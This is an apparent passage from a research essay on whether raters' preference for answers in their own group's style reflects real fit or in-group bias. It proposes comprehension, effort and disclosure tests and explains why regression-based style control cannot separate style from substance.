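One side would count style preferences as successful alignment, both because a familiar style can be easier to follow and because style can show respect. Korean verb endings, for example, vary with the degree of politeness, and an answer that addresses an elderly user like a child is a bad answer even if its advice is sound. Rewriting every answer in one neutral style would remove something these raters reasonably care about.

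Those who see the preference as in-group bias would say that a familiar style can win approval without making an answer more helpful. For example, a regional greeting at the top of a medical answer doesn't improve the diagnosis. If the greeting raises the score only because raters associate it with their own group, the increase reflects favouritism.

Some features of a group's style can meet its members' needs while others merely feel familiar, so it makes sense to test what each feature does. Researchers could start with comprehension, by giving people the same advice in both groups' styles and asking what it tells them to do. If 80% of group A understand the advice in their own group's style and 70% in the other, the style serves a need whether or not anyone prefers it. Some answers should contain a planted mistake, because a familiar style might also make people less alert to errors.

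Effort is a second measure, since people may understand both versions equally well but read one faster or ask fewer follow-up questions. The length of a conversation is harder to interpret, because longer messages can mean that people are enjoying themselves or that they are struggling to be understood. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), people wrote more to a more humanlike chatbot, but overall they didn't entrust it with significantly more points in a game with real rewards. In one version of the experiment, Japanese participants reported trusting it less and were less inclined to use it again.

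Neither test covers respect, which people may value even if it doesn't help them understand. To test for this, researchers could tell raters that both answers give the same advice and that one program produced both wordings, so the wording doesn't show whose feedback trained the model. Raters would then choose again. If the 0.06 falls to 0.04, about a third of it probably came from what raters had inferred about the source or the advice. The remaining 0.04 would be a liking for the style itself. This test would provide only partial evidence, because some people might still choose their group's style out of loyalty, or avoid it because they think a computer should sound formal.

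Under the definition of fit used here, gains in comprehension and effort clearly count, because they serve people's needs regardless of who they think made the model. A preference that survives disclosure arguably counts too, because people are entitled to care how a machine addresses them. An elderly Korean user, for example, may reasonably consider politeness part of an answer's quality. Rating points that disappear after disclosure don't count, because the answer is as useful as it was before.

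Even the points that count may not justify a separate model. If raters' remaining preference after disclosure is only for a certain tone, a setting that lets users choose the tone would be enough. It would also suit the many members who don't want their group's style. Participants in Sandoval and colleagues' study often asked for such a choice.

### Why a regression cannot settle the cause

Measuring the style of existing answers and removing its effect statistically would take much less work than rewriting them. *WorldPM* (2025) applies a version of this, known as style control, to programs that predict people's preferences. For each pair of answers, the researchers measure differences in style and give those differences their own weight in the prediction, which lets them assess content separately.

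Style and substance tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose the own-group advantage is 0.36 on half the prompts and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.18. On the first half, each model gives its group's favoured advice and uses one of its group's proverbs. On the second half, it does neither. Regressing the advantage on proverbs alone would give them a coefficient of 0.36, as if style explained the whole advantage. Regressing it on advice alone would give advice the same coefficient. Including both in one regression wouldn't help, because neither ever occurs without the other.

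Real answers are less extreme, but the problem remains whenever an unmeasured difference accompanies a measured one. A researcher who controls for length and formatting may still miss differences in tone, directness and local references. But controlling for more features can hide real differences in fit. This happens with length if model A's answers are longer because they explain more and group A needs the explanation.

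A regression is more useful for choosing which features to test than for showing what causes the preference. If proverbs predict the own-group advantage and length doesn't, researchers can write the same advice with and without a proverb and randomly assign the versions to new raters. If the scores stay the same, the proverb didn't cause the preference, even though it predicted it.
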